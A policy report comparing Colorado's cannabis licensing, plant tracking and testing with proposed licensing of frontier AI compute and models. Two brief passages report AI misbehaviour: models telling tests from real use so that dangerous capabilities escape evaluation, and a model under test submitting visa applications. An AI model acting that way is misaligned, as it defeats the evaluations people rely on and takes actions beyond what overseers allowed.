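# Colorado's licensed cannabis market as a precedent for licensing and tracking frontier AI computing power and model access

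## What is being compared, and why?

Colorado has let companies sell cannabis to adults for recreational use since 1 January 2014, and was the first US state to do so. A company needs a licence to grow, process, test or sell the plant, and the state can refuse the licence, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. A state database tracks each plant from nursery to sale. Legislators and researchers have proposed similar controls for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Some proposals would license the companies that build the models, some would track the specialised chips that do the computing, and some would allow a model's release only after testing.

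Nobody can tell by looking at a vape cartridge whether it contains pesticide, or by looking at an AI model's file whether the model would help a stranger break into a hospital's network. Regulators of either product therefore have to go by who made it, where it has been, or how it did in a test. This report compares the two because Colorado has used all three methods for more than a decade, and its auditors and journalists have published a good deal about how each has gone. Chips and models differ from plants in ways that matter, so lessons from cannabis need checking before they are applied to AI.

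### Colorado's system in outline

Colorado voters approved medical cannabis in 2000 and recreational cannabis in 2012, both times by amending the state constitution. According to the Colorado Office of the State Auditor's *Marijuana Enforcement Division* (2023), the 2012 amendment called for the state to treat cannabis much like alcohol. Buyers would have to prove their age, and sales to anyone under 21 would remain illegal. "Legitimate, taxpaying business people, and not criminal actors" would do the selling, and labels and other rules would inform and protect consumers.

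Cannabis remained illegal under federal law, so Colorado's market depended on federal prosecutors leaving it alone. In *Guidance Regarding Marijuana Enforcement*, a memorandum to those prosecutors, Deputy Attorney General Cole (2013) listed eight enforcement priorities. They included preventing sales to minors, revenue for criminal gangs, and diversion, the movement of cannabis out of the licensed chain, in this case into other states. Cole expected the states' controls to be "effective in practice" as well as robust on paper, and warned that the federal government might otherwise challenge a state's regulatory structure itself. The Justice Department withdrew the memorandum in 2018, but the Colorado Department of Revenue's slides, *Regulated Marijuana 101* (2020), still described its priorities as relevant.

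The Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services' *Colorado Law Summary* lists the licences that cannabis businesses need at each stage. Cultivation facilities grow the plant, manufacturers turn it into concentrates and other products, testing facilities check samples, transporters move the goods, and retail stores sell them. A business needs one licence from the state and another from its town or county, which may instead ban cannabis businesses altogether, an option called local opt-out.

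The Marijuana Enforcement Division (the Division), part of the state's Department of Revenue, issues the state licences and inspects the holders. Everyone who owns or works for a cannabis business must pass a fingerprint-based criminal record check, and the business must document its owners and the sources of its money. The Division's figures for 2025, as given in The Marijuana Herald's *Colorado Report Highlights 99% Underage Compliance Rate, Over 2,100 Licensed Marijuana Businesses*, include 687 stores, 478 retail cultivation sites, 210 manufacturers of retail products and 25,401 licensed employees. The Division had 26 field investigators for about 2,100 business licences, or roughly 80 each.

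State law also requires seed-to-sale tracking, a record of every licensed plant and package from cultivation to retail sale. Colorado keeps this record in a database called METRC, which uses radio tags, and licensees must account for their stock in it every day. The legislature's stated purpose, in *Section 44-10-202* of the Colorado Revised Statutes, is to prevent cannabis from a licensed business from reaching anyone except through a licensed outlet. Such leakage is called diversion. The opposite problem is inversion, in which someone brings unlicensed material into the licensed chain and records it as if it belonged there. Inversion turned out to matter a great deal in Colorado, where intoxicating products made from hemp entered the licensed market despite a state ban, as Osher and Wyloge (2026) reported in *Smoke and Mirrors*.

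The last part of the system is testing, in which a licensed laboratory examines samples from a batch for potency and contaminants and issues a certificate. This is meant to protect customers from dangers that neither they nor the shopkeeper could detect. However, *Colorado Marijuana Regulators Failed to Protect Consumers From Potential Contamination, Audit Finds* (Osher, 2026) reports that, according to a state audit, nearly 75% of the marijuana processed from 2023 through 2025 evaded pesticide tests.

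### Frontier AI in outline

Building a frontier AI model takes a very large amount of computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers first collect and clean an immense set of examples, such as text from across the internet. They then train the model by running these examples through a network of simple processing units. Each time the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. The first and most computationally intensive stage of training lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Some developers own the chips and others rent them. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

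Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second, about the rated speed of a good AI chip of the early 2020s, would need some 3,200 years to complete such a run. Fifty thousand of these chips would need 23 days, and rather longer in practice, because chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law applies. Thresholds around this size appeal to legislators because few organisations can reach them and such large runs are hard to hide.

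Training produces the model weights, the numbers that record the final strength of each connection. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. Most developers of leading models keep the weights on their own servers and sell model access, so customers send requests and receive answers without holding the weights. Others publish open-weight models, which anyone may download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall an open-weight model after release, that users can remove its safeguards more easily, and that nobody monitors its use on private machines.

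Training compute has become a less reliable guide to a model's capability. Recent gains have come increasingly from refining a model after its main training and from using more compute each time someone runs it. Model distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, also lets a small developer gain much of a large model's skill cheaply. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples.

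The harms that AI licensing is meant to prevent are far more serious than those from contaminated cannabis. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, a skill useful to both attackers and defenders. Several developers added safeguards to models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Another worry is loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Experts judged in February 2026 that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities for this but were improving in the relevant areas.

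Colorado's age checks and pesticide tests mostly protect the buyer. With AI, the buyer may be the one who causes harm, and the people at risk may never have used the product. A customer check therefore serves a different purpose in each system, even where the procedure looks the same.

### What a licence attaches to

People may usually act until a rule stops them, but licensing reverses that order. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) describes it as permission that a provider must obtain before entering the market, and cites the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, who treat a licensed activity as unlawful until the applicant has shown otherwise. Colorado's rules and the proposals for AI attach permission to different things, and sorting the rules by what the permission attaches to makes the two systems easier to compare. This sorting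 is an inference from how the rules work, and no source cited so far proposes it.

The state approves **a person or site**, such as a grower, a shop, an employee or the premises where the work happens. This is licensing in the ordinary sense. *AI Model Registries* (2024) distinguishes it from mandatory standards, which govern how an activity must be done rather than who may do it. For AI, the licence holder could be a company that trains large models or the operator of a data centre. The regulator bases its approval on facts about the applicant, such as criminal record, finances and competence, but can learn little from them about what the applicant will do a year later.

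**A traceable object.** Colorado tags cannabis plants and packages so that regulators can follow them as they change hands. The AI counterpart is the chip, and some engineers want chips to enforce permission as well as be tracked, which a plant tag can't do because the plant keeps growing if a grower cuts the tag off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which a chip would need a cryptographic licence, a digital key from some authority, to take part in a very large training run. The developer would first have to pass an audit, and the key could expire, so the authority could revoke permission by not renewing it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists the parts such a scheme needs: the licence, a meter that counts the chip's work and a means of slowing the chip down. It distinguishes this scheme from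 the export licence that a government issues to a seller.

**The permission can depend on a property of the product**, meaning what it is or does, regardless of who made it or where it has been. Colorado tests cannabis batches for contaminants and for their level of THC, the intoxicating compound. The AI equivalent is a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, including harmful tasks. This approach depends entirely on the test. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) looks to the US regulators of aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants for templates for this kind of approval, which has its own long debate.

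The compute threshold falls awkwardly between these categories. It uses an input, the amount of computation, to guess at a property, the danger. Colorado has a rough parallel in its exemption for home growing, which allows an adult to grow up to six plants, only three of them flowering, without a licence. Treating a small quantity as a sign of small risk is sound for cannabis, because six plants yield only a limited amount of the drug, but shakier for AI, because a model's weights can be copied a million times at almost no cost.

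### Counterparts, close and loose

The table pairs the main parts of the two systems. The pairs are again an inference.

| Colorado | Frontier AI | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Cultivation site | Data centre | Fair. Both are fixed places that an inspector can visit, though a model's developer may only rent the data centre. |
| Plant tag | Chip identity | Loose in one respect. Each gives a physical item its own number, but the plant becomes the product and the chip is equipment. |
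| Testing laboratory | Model evaluator | Loose. A laboratory looks for known substances in a sample; an evaluator looks for abilities that nobody has fully listed. |
| Shop | Model provider | Loose. A shop hands the product over; a provider usually keeps it and sells the use of it. |

The second row is the one most likely to mislead. Tracking chips is closer to tracking a grower's lamps than to tracking the plants. It can reveal who has the means to produce a model, and perhaps how heavily they are using those means. Colorado detects diversion by checking whether what came out matches what went in. That kind of count can work for chips but not for model weights, because copying the weights leaves the original in place.

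Cannabis testing is also an imperfect precedent for AI testing because AI models increasingly behave differently when they are tested, which cannabis samples do not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models' growing ability to tell a test from real use could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. It also describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release fail to predict how a model performs, or what risk it poses, in the world. The institutions that do the testing are more comparable than they first appear. Colorado licenses its laboratories as well as its growers, and *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which governments would license private regulators and audit their results.

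An AI provider that keeps its model's weights private has more control over how customers use its product than any cannabis retailer, because it can monitor their use and cut off access in the middle of a project. A developer that publishes the weights has less control than a retailer, since others can copy and run the model themselves, much as someone given a cutting can grow more cannabis.

### Who has compared the two before

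Hardly anyone has made this comparison. The most direct attempt is mg Magazine's *Notes From the Other New Industry*, an opinion piece in a cannabis trade magazine that Anthropic's AI model Claude generated on 20 April 2026 at the editor's invitation. It compares the industries' commercial cultures, arguing that both grew fast under rules written by people who did not understand them, and that AI is now where cannabis stood around 2015, with plenty of capital and in a hurry. It also complains that AI companies found banks and investors easily while cannabis companies did not, although AI could do more damage. The piece does not discuss licences, seed-to-sale tracking or laboratory tests, and it is weak evidence about either industry because a product of one of them generated it. Cannabis Equipment News' *Frankenstein Is Coming for Cannabis* covers a different subject, namely how new AI laws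 will combine with the rules that cannabis companies already follow.

Legal writers on AI have mostly drawn on older cases, including drugs, steamboat boilers and meat. With boilers, for example, Congress first required inspections in 1838 without defining "safe", and local judges appointed the inspectors. It added detailed standards in 1852 and a central inspection service only in 1871, after a long run of explosions. Unlike boilers, cannabis has a tracked chain of custody, which operates under a national government that is hostile or at best indifferent. The case is also recent, so the records are digital and many of the people who wrote the rules can still explain them.

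### What a single case can prove

Nuclear weapons are the most popular analogy for AI, and the debate over that analogy helps clarify what to expect from a comparison with cannabis. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that the two technologies differ too much because AI is digital, hard to detect and useful across the whole economy. Hatz replies that much of the analogy's value does not depend on similarity, since it gives researchers concepts and warnings and makes ambitious proposals possible to discuss. Even finding that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI is useful. This is a persuasive defense of analogies as a source of ideas, but a regulator choosing between licensing schemes wants evidence that one of them will work.

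Colorado's experience can show that a state is able to build a given system, and a single clear failure is enough to refute the claim that such a system cannot fail in that way. It cannot show how much difference licensing made, because no otherwise identical state legalised cannabis without licences. Other states are poor substitutes. Pérez-Dávila, Iliff and Hahn (2026), in *A policy playbook for building and fixing adult-use cannabis markets*, call legalisation a bundle of design choices and caution that what works in Colorado may not work in New York. Route Fifty's *26 states may soon need to regulate cannabis* (2024) gives an example. Colorado at first set no limit on the number of licences, while Washington, which voted for legalisation in the same month, capped its shops at 334 and later at 556. If the two markets then diverged, the cause could be the cap, company size, or the rules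 on owning both farms and shops.

Whether a Colorado failure is relevant to AI depends on what caused it. If false entries got into METRC because licensees type in their own data, a chip register that relies on owners to report where their chips are has the same weakness. If the cause was instead having 26 investigators for 2,100 licences, the problem may not carry over, because only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model and an AI regulator with the same staff could assign several people to each.

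## How did Colorado open its market in stages?

In June 2013, six months before the first recreational sales, the Division had 17 employees in total. It had about twice as many earlier in the same financial year, but the state ran short of money and reassigned the rest. These figures and the reason for the cut come from the Colorado Office of Policy, Research and Regulatory Reform's *2018 Sunset Reviews* (2018), an evaluation that state law requires before legislators renew a regulatory programme. A staff of 17 could hardly have vetted a new industry in six months. Colorado instead opened the market to companies that already held its medical licences, limited how much each could grow, and wrote many of the safety rules after sales had begun.

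### From patients to shops

Colorado's first legal cannabis was medical. Amendment 20, which voters approved on 7 November 2000, gave patients a defence against state criminal charges if their doctors had advised them to use cannabis. It generally limited them to two ounces and six plants. Under the amendment, patients were to grow their own cannabis or have a caregiver grow it, but dispensaries opened anyway, and towns and counties began to license them.

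In October 2009 the US Justice Department advised federal prosecutors not to spend resources on people who clearly complied with state medical cannabis laws. In 2010 the Colorado legislature, faced with a patchwork of local rules, passed the Medical Marijuana Code, which created state licences for dispensaries, growers and makers of cannabis-infused products. A business that was open with local approval on 1 July 2010 could keep operating if it applied for a state licence by 1 August. The state then refused new applicants for almost two years. According to *Marijuana Handbook* (Chapman, Dohrman and colleagues, 2024), a guide by the legislature's staff, the pause gave local governments time to decide whether to license, regulate or ban the trade. It also let the Division learn its job with a fixed set of companies.

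Amendment 64, which legalised recreational use, passed in November 2012 and wrote a timetable into the state constitution. The Department of Revenue had to adopt rules by 1 July 2013, accept applications from 1 October, and decide on each one within 45 to 90 days. If the department neither issued a licence nor gave reasons for refusing one within 90 days, the applicant could apply directly to the town or county and open with local approval alone. The deadline for applications filed on the first day was 30 December 2013, and shops opened on 1 January 2014.

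Governor John Hickenlooper had opposed the amendment, but on the day it took effect, 10 December 2012, he appointed a 24-member task force to plan how to implement it. Its members included regulators, police, prosecutors, defence lawyers, public health officials, consumers and people from the medical cannabis trade. In March 2013 the task force delivered 165 pages and 58 recommendations, according to IDPC's *Report of Colorado's marijuana task force issues* (2013). The Retail Marijuana Code, which the legislature passed that year, followed several of them closely. The best source on the reasoning behind the rules is *Lessons Learned from the Governor's Task Force to Implement Amendment 64* (2013) by Sam Kamin, a law professor who served on the task force.

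### Known companies first

Until 1 October 2014, only companies with a medical licence in good standing could get a recreational one, so newcomers missed the first nine months of sales. Medical dispensaries had sold nearly $200 million of cannabis to about 100,000 registered patients in 2012. Kamin expected the market to grow at least tenfold once several million adults could buy, so the head start was valuable.

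Kamin was surprised to find that the main push for the rule came from the regulators, not the companies. The regulators wanted a system they knew they could run and licensees who had shown that they would follow the rules. Scores of unknown applicants would have swamped the Division, because the state's Bureau of Investigation sometimes took more than six months to complete a criminal record check and the constitution allowed 90 days for the whole decision. Kamin accepts that the rule gave existing licensees a windfall, but he describes an alignment of interests between them and the regulators. He thinks it too simple to call this regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

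The Division may not have known these companies well. It had been through layoffs, and a report critical of its management and oversight came out shortly after the task force finished. The state had checked the owners' records and knew where the premises were, but it did not have a history of inspecting them regularly. The nine months also did not give the Division lasting capacity to inspect new businesses. The Colorado Office of the State Auditor found that between the 2019 and 2022 financial years the Division failed to inspect 40 of 112 newly licensed shops within a year of approving them, although its policy was to try to inspect them all.

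### The other devices and their reasons

Colorado used fingerprint checks to keep criminals out of the trade, as voters had wanted. The code barred anyone who had finished a felony sentence in the previous five years, or generally ten for a drug felony, with an exception for cannabis possession that would no longer count as a felony. Owners also had to disclose everyone with a direct or indirect financial interest, to make it harder for people who could not get a licence to run a shop through someone who could.

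The task force copied the unusual 70/30 rule from the medical code. A shop had to grow at least 70% of what it sold, and could sell no more than 30% of its own crop to other businesses. The rule was meant to restrain the industry's growth and make diversion harder, since stock is easier to track when one company both grows and sells it. Kamin compares it to making a liquor shop brew 70% of its own beer. Washington, which legalised recreational cannabis on the same day, forbade growers to own shops, and Colorado forbids the equivalent for alcohol.

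According to Reason's *11 Rules for Legal Pot in Colorado*, many medical operators fought to keep the 70/30 rule. Police, prosecutors and public health officials also wanted to keep it. According to Kamin, their main argument was that federal agents had largely left Colorado's medical market alone while the rule was in force, so they did not want to disturb the arrangement. He thought plant tracking and background checks deserved more of the credit for that federal restraint. The rule lapsed for recreational shops after 30 September 2014, while the medical market kept a version of it until 2019.

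Production limits lasted longer. Under the rules in force in 2018, a new recreational grower could have up to 1,800 plants at a time. After at least one harvest season of sales through licensed channels, it could ask to move up a tier, to 3,600 plants, then 6,000, then 10,200 and beyond. Regulators probably reasoned that surplus cannabis with no legal buyer was the most likely to leave the licensed supply chain.

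The state and local governments issued separate licences and divided the work of reviewing applications. Businesses applied to the state, which sent a copy and half the fee to the town or county. The state investigated the people and money behind the business, and the local authority could rule on the location, opening hours and number of businesses. If the local authority refused, the state had to revoke its own licence. Until 2013, the state waited for local approval before approving a medical business. A law passed that year let the state finish its part first, which removed one cause of delay without weakening the local veto.

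Finally, Colorado gave its cannabis codes expiry dates. Under a 1976 state law, the first of its kind in the United States, many regulatory programmes end on a set day unless the legislature votes to continue them. Before that day, a state office carries out a sunset review to assess whether the public still needs the regulation and whether a less restrictive version would do. Officials reviewed the medical code in 2014, the recreational code in 2015 and both in 2018. After the 2015 review, the Colorado General Assembly's act *Retail Marijuana Sunset* (2016) continued the recreational code and aligned its testing rules with those of the medical code. After the 2018 review, the legislature merged the two codes, and the combined code expires on 1 September 2028.

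These reviews found gaps. The 2018 review, which came more than four years after the market opened, made 20 recommendations. One was that the licensing authority should be able to ask a court for injunctions and investigative subpoenas. Another was that hemp used in licensed products should enter the regulated system and be tested. The review had no power to make that change, and years later hemp became a route by which unlicensed THC reached Colorado's shops.

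### Duties that came late

Seed-to-sale tracking was in place only just in time for opening day. Cannabis Business Times' *How We Got Here* reports that the grower Strawberry Fields had about 30 days' notice to tag its plants and get the system running by midnight on 31 December 2013. Other duties followed over the next five years. The pesticide date below comes from the same article, and the other dates come from the Colorado Office of Policy, Research and Regulatory Reform.

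| Duty | When it came |
|---|---|
| Official conversion of an ounce of flower into concentrates and other products | Rules due by January 2016 |
| Standard warning symbol on recreational edibles | Rules due by January 2016 |
| Any compulsory testing of medical cannabis | Law passed in 2015 |
| Ban on edibles shaped like people, animals or fruit | Law passed in 2016 |
| Pesticide testing | 2018 |
| International certification of laboratories | Required by January 2019 |

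Contaminant testing is the clearest example of a safeguard that lagged behind sales. A year after sales began, the Division was ordering only potency tests and had struggled to define what contaminant tests should look for, according to Cannabis Business Times' *Colorado marijuana still not tested for contaminants*. Washington had been testing for contaminants for nearly six months, and more than 13% of its products had failed for contaminants such as mould, salmonella and E. coli. Colorado had no comparable failure rate because it was not ordering the tests.

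Federal law explains part of the delay. Growers of other crops use pesticides registered by the US Environmental Protection Agency, but cannabis was a banned drug, which complicated registration. Colorado's agriculture department lists pesticides that growers may use. According to Chapman and colleagues, nobody has tested those products for health effects, and the department gives no assurance that they are safe on cannabis. The state had to set safety limits without the research that federal regulators normally supply.

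The law limits a customer to an ounce "or its equivalent", which is easy to apply to dried flower but hard to apply to a vape cartridge or a chocolate bar. In 2014 the legislature told the department to work out the equivalents by 2016. By 2017 recreational shops were selling 9.3 million edible items and 3.8 million units of concentrate a year. A limit set in ounces suited the older product better than these newer ones, and compute thresholds have a similar weakness because they count only the operations used in training.

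States that legalised later could start with stricter rules. Oregon required pesticide tests from the time recreational growers started in 2016, and one Oregon grower told Cannabis Business Times that he was glad his state had come third. Colorado's customers bore much of the risk while the state found out what to test for.

### Towns that refused

A town or county can opt out by ordinance or by popular vote. *Colorado Revised Statutes Section 44-10-104* requires county residents who want to start such a vote to collect signatures from 15% of registered voters. Local authorities can also restrict the market without banning it. Denver's council capped the number of recreational shops and growing sites, according to the city's *Marijuana Annual Report 2024* (2024), and five counties let existing medical businesses convert but allowed no new ones.

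Most local governments did not allow recreational cannabis businesses. In April 2017, 168 municipalities had opted out, 69 allowed at least one kind of business and eight had moratoria. In August 2017, 39 of the 64 counties had bans or moratoria. According to the Colorado Marijuana Enforcement Division's *2018 Annual Update*, 209 of 322 towns and counties banned both medical and recreational businesses at the end of 2018, and 101 allowed recreational ones. The Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services notes that the state shares part of its cannabis sales tax with local governments that have shops, in proportion to their sales, so towns with bans get none of that money.

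Local governments can ban cannabis shops and farms, but they may not restrict an adult's right to possess, use or grow the plant at home, and residents of a town without shops can buy in the next one. Colorado Springs, the state's second-largest city, allowed medical dispensaries but refused recreational sales for more than a decade. Its residents could meanwhile drive a few miles to recreational shops in Manitou Springs, a small town on its western edge. The city's voters approved recreational sales in November 2024 and the first licences took effect in April 2025, as The Gazette (2026) reported. Businesses there said that the extra sales had steadied the local industry and helped to pay for city projects.

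The effect of the bans is harder to measure, partly because the Division's list of them was incomplete. When Cannabis Business Times obtained the list, it covered 138 local authorities, although Colorado has 273 municipalities. A spokesperson said that the missing ones had most likely either not opted in or not sent an update. Towns also chose for themselves whether to ban shops, so those with bans probably differed from their neighbours in politics, wealth and drug use before any shops opened. A simple comparison would mix up those differences with the effect of the bans.

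The nearest AI equivalent to a cannabis farm is the data centre, and a town can refuse one through its planning rules. Refusal spares the town the noise and the demand for power and water, much as a cannabis ban spares it the smell and the shopfronts, but it does not keep the models out. Cannabis customers in Colorado Springs at least had to make a trip, which probably discouraged some of them, whereas a model on a server in another state responds as quickly as one on a server down the road. The developer can also build in the next county and train the same model there.

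A town's power over AI is more useful when the town is the customer, because it can decide whether its police or other departments use a model and on what terms. Colorado's constitution gives employers and property owners a similar power, which gets less attention than the opt-out. They may forbid cannabis on their premises whatever the town has decided. These powers are not licences, and they do not protect residents from what people elsewhere do with a model.

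### A market that federal law forbade

Colorado opened its market while cannabis was still banned under federal law. Growing more than 1,000 plants carried a federal sentence of ten years to life, so a grower who filled Colorado's lowest tier of 1,800 plants risked that sentence. Kamin told the task force's first meeting, half in jest, that its members might be arrested for helping people break federal law.

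After the vote, the governor asked the federal government what it planned to do, but the task force finished its work without an answer. Its guesses about what would provoke a crackdown therefore shaped the rules. The task force supported sales to visitors from other states, but in smaller amounts, to make it too much trouble to collect enough to smuggle home. It kept a rule that owners must have lived in Colorado for two years because it expected federal officials to dislike cannabis money crossing state lines. It rejected state-run shops partly because the state would be ordering its own employees to commit federal crimes.

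On 29 August 2013, four months before Colorado's retail market opened, Deputy Attorney General Cole sent federal prosecutors a memorandum on marijuana enforcement. It relied on prosecutors' discretion and changed no law. There was already reason to distrust such guidance, because the Justice Department had followed its lenient 2009 advice with a warning in 2011 that the advice had never been meant to shield commercial growers and sellers. The department withdrew the 2013 memorandum on 4 January 2018, but Colorado's market continued, and total sales reached about $2.2 billion in 2020. By then the market employed tens of thousands of licensed workers and paid large sums in tax, which may have protected it better than the memorandum had.

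In December 2014 the neighbouring states of Nebraska and Oklahoma asked the US Supreme Court, which can hear disputes between states directly, to strike down the parts of Amendment 64 that set up the licensed trade. They argued that federal drug law overrode it, and that cannabis coming over the border from Colorado was burdening their police and courts. In March 2016 the Court declined to hear the case without giving reasons, so it did not decide whether federal law overrode Colorado's licences. Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented.

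Nebraska and Oklahoma did not challenge legal possession. Kamin suggests this was probably because the federal government can enforce its own drug laws in Colorado but cannot make a state pass or restore a criminal law. If the two states had won, Coloradans could still have possessed cannabis under state law, but there would have been no licensed shops to sell it and no state inspectors to check it.

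Federal policy has since moved towards the state systems. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved medical cannabis covered by a qualifying state licence into Schedule III, a less restricted class of drugs. By late October the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had begun to approve more than 900 dispensaries (Zimmermann, *DEA begins granting federal approval to over 900 medical marijuana dispensaries*, 2026). State licences, which federal law once disregarded, are now a way to qualify for federal approval. Recreational cannabis has to wait for the outcome of a separate hearing, in which the DEA filed its final brief in November (Angell, *DEA files final brief in cannabis rescheduling hearing*, 2026).

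Colorado permitted what federal law forbade, whereas states that regulate AI add duties that federal law does not impose. The constitutional rule that protected Colorado's decision to stop punishing possession would do little to protect those duties, because Congress can override a state's requirements more easily than it can make a state prohibit something. This is an inference from the general principle, and no court has settled the question for AI.

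### Could AI be licensed in the same stages?

Colorado could move in stages because it already had licensed companies, a product that people knew, and time. AI has much less of each, though the lack of licensed companies matters least, because Washington opened its recreational market without first having a regulated medical trade and was testing for contaminants sooner than Colorado. Illinois instead let the 22 growers from its medical programme supply recreational buyers. An executive at one of the 22 told Cannabis Business Times that limiting the number of growers had let the state learn how to regulate, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

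No regulator has licensed the leading AI developers as Colorado licensed dispensaries, although some states have begun to require safety disclosures from the largest developers. A government could create a comparable group of licensed developers by copying Colorado's 2010 medical code. It would require every developer above some compute threshold to apply by a set date, let existing developers keep operating in the meantime, and inspect them before admitting others. This would also give existing developers an advantage like the one Colorado's dispensaries gained from nine months without new competitors. Nine months could cover several AI model releases, and the licensed developers would gain data, customers and money for chips that latecomers might never match.

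Familiarity with the drug matters more. People had used cannabis for generations before Colorado licensed it, and regulators knew roughly what it did to them. The gaps in their knowledge were narrower, such as pesticide residues and the right dose in a chocolate bar. Colorado could open first and test later because a bad batch harmed mainly the people who bought it, and the batch would run out. Those limits are a poor defence of the delay, but they explain why Colorado got through it. Neither limit holds for a dangerous open-weight model, so it would have to be tested before release.

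AI also changes faster than cannabis. Colorado had three and a half years between the start of state medical licensing and the first recreational sale, and the plant stayed much the same throughout. Three and a half years before December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-4 was less than three months old and was the most capable model on public sale. Rules written for it would have missed much of what matters about today's models. Colorado's review dates would be too far apart for AI for the same reason, since its current code runs for nine years between its last renewal and its expiry.

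The production tiers look like the most useful device to borrow. A developer might train up to one level of compute, operate the resulting model under inspection for a while, and only then apply for the next level. To move up a tier in Colorado, licensees had to show evidence of lawful sales, which a regulator can count. An AI regulator would need evidence that the last model had been safe in use, and would have to define "safe" in advance. Each application for a new level could also trigger a review of whether to renew the rules, however soon it came.

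## Which licences for frontier AI exist or have been proposed?

As of early December 2026, no US law requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases an AI model. Three states have passed laws that make developers publish safety information or hire auditors, and several bills in Congress would go further. The federal government has held back models made by two leading companies since June, although it describes its review programme as voluntary.

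People use "licensing" for different kinds of duty. A disclosure duty makes a developer publish or report something, but the developer may carry on whatever the document shows. An audit duty has an outsider check the developer's work, usually without stopping it. A permission duty, the only one that creates a licence, makes the developer wait until an official agrees. Colorado imposes all three on the same cannabis companies, through METRC records, laboratory tests and licences.

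### Laws that require disclosure or audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a disclosure law that covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Covered companies must publish a transparency report when they release a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, but no official has to approve it before a model goes on sale. Covered companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law.

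Before SB 53, California's legislature tried SB 1047, a bill that came closer to requiring permission. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), it would have required risk assessments, safeguards and outside audits before release, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, although he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He objected partly because a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

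New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The state has already opened registration for these companies, which lets it identify who is building frontier models without judging whether they should be doing so.

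Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A developer may release several models between audits, so the auditors will probably learn more about its procedures than about any particular model.

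The EU AI Act covers smaller models than the American laws do. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Fifty thousand chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, would reach that total in a little over two days. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It does not need the Commission's approval before releasing the model. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model already on the market.

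China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI come closer to a licence. They require providers of public-facing services that could sway opinion to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The rules largely concern the content of chatbot answers, so they are a poor guide to licensing models for dangerous abilities.

### Federal control without a licensing law

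On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give national security agencies early access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Under one clause, nothing in the order authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

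Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public use. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request and after telling the government who they were. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, which describes these events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that they amount to licensing in practice. The think tank is a determined opponent of the administration, but Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reached much the same view in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of an AI policy newsletter. They wrote that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

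In early August the administration agreed a voluntary framework with the leading companies and declined to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. Their reaction is understandable, because it is hard to prepare for a review without seeing its criteria.

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter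 (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

The Super Intelligence Force first acted after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-October the Force had started a 120-day programme of work and told laboratories to report incidents.

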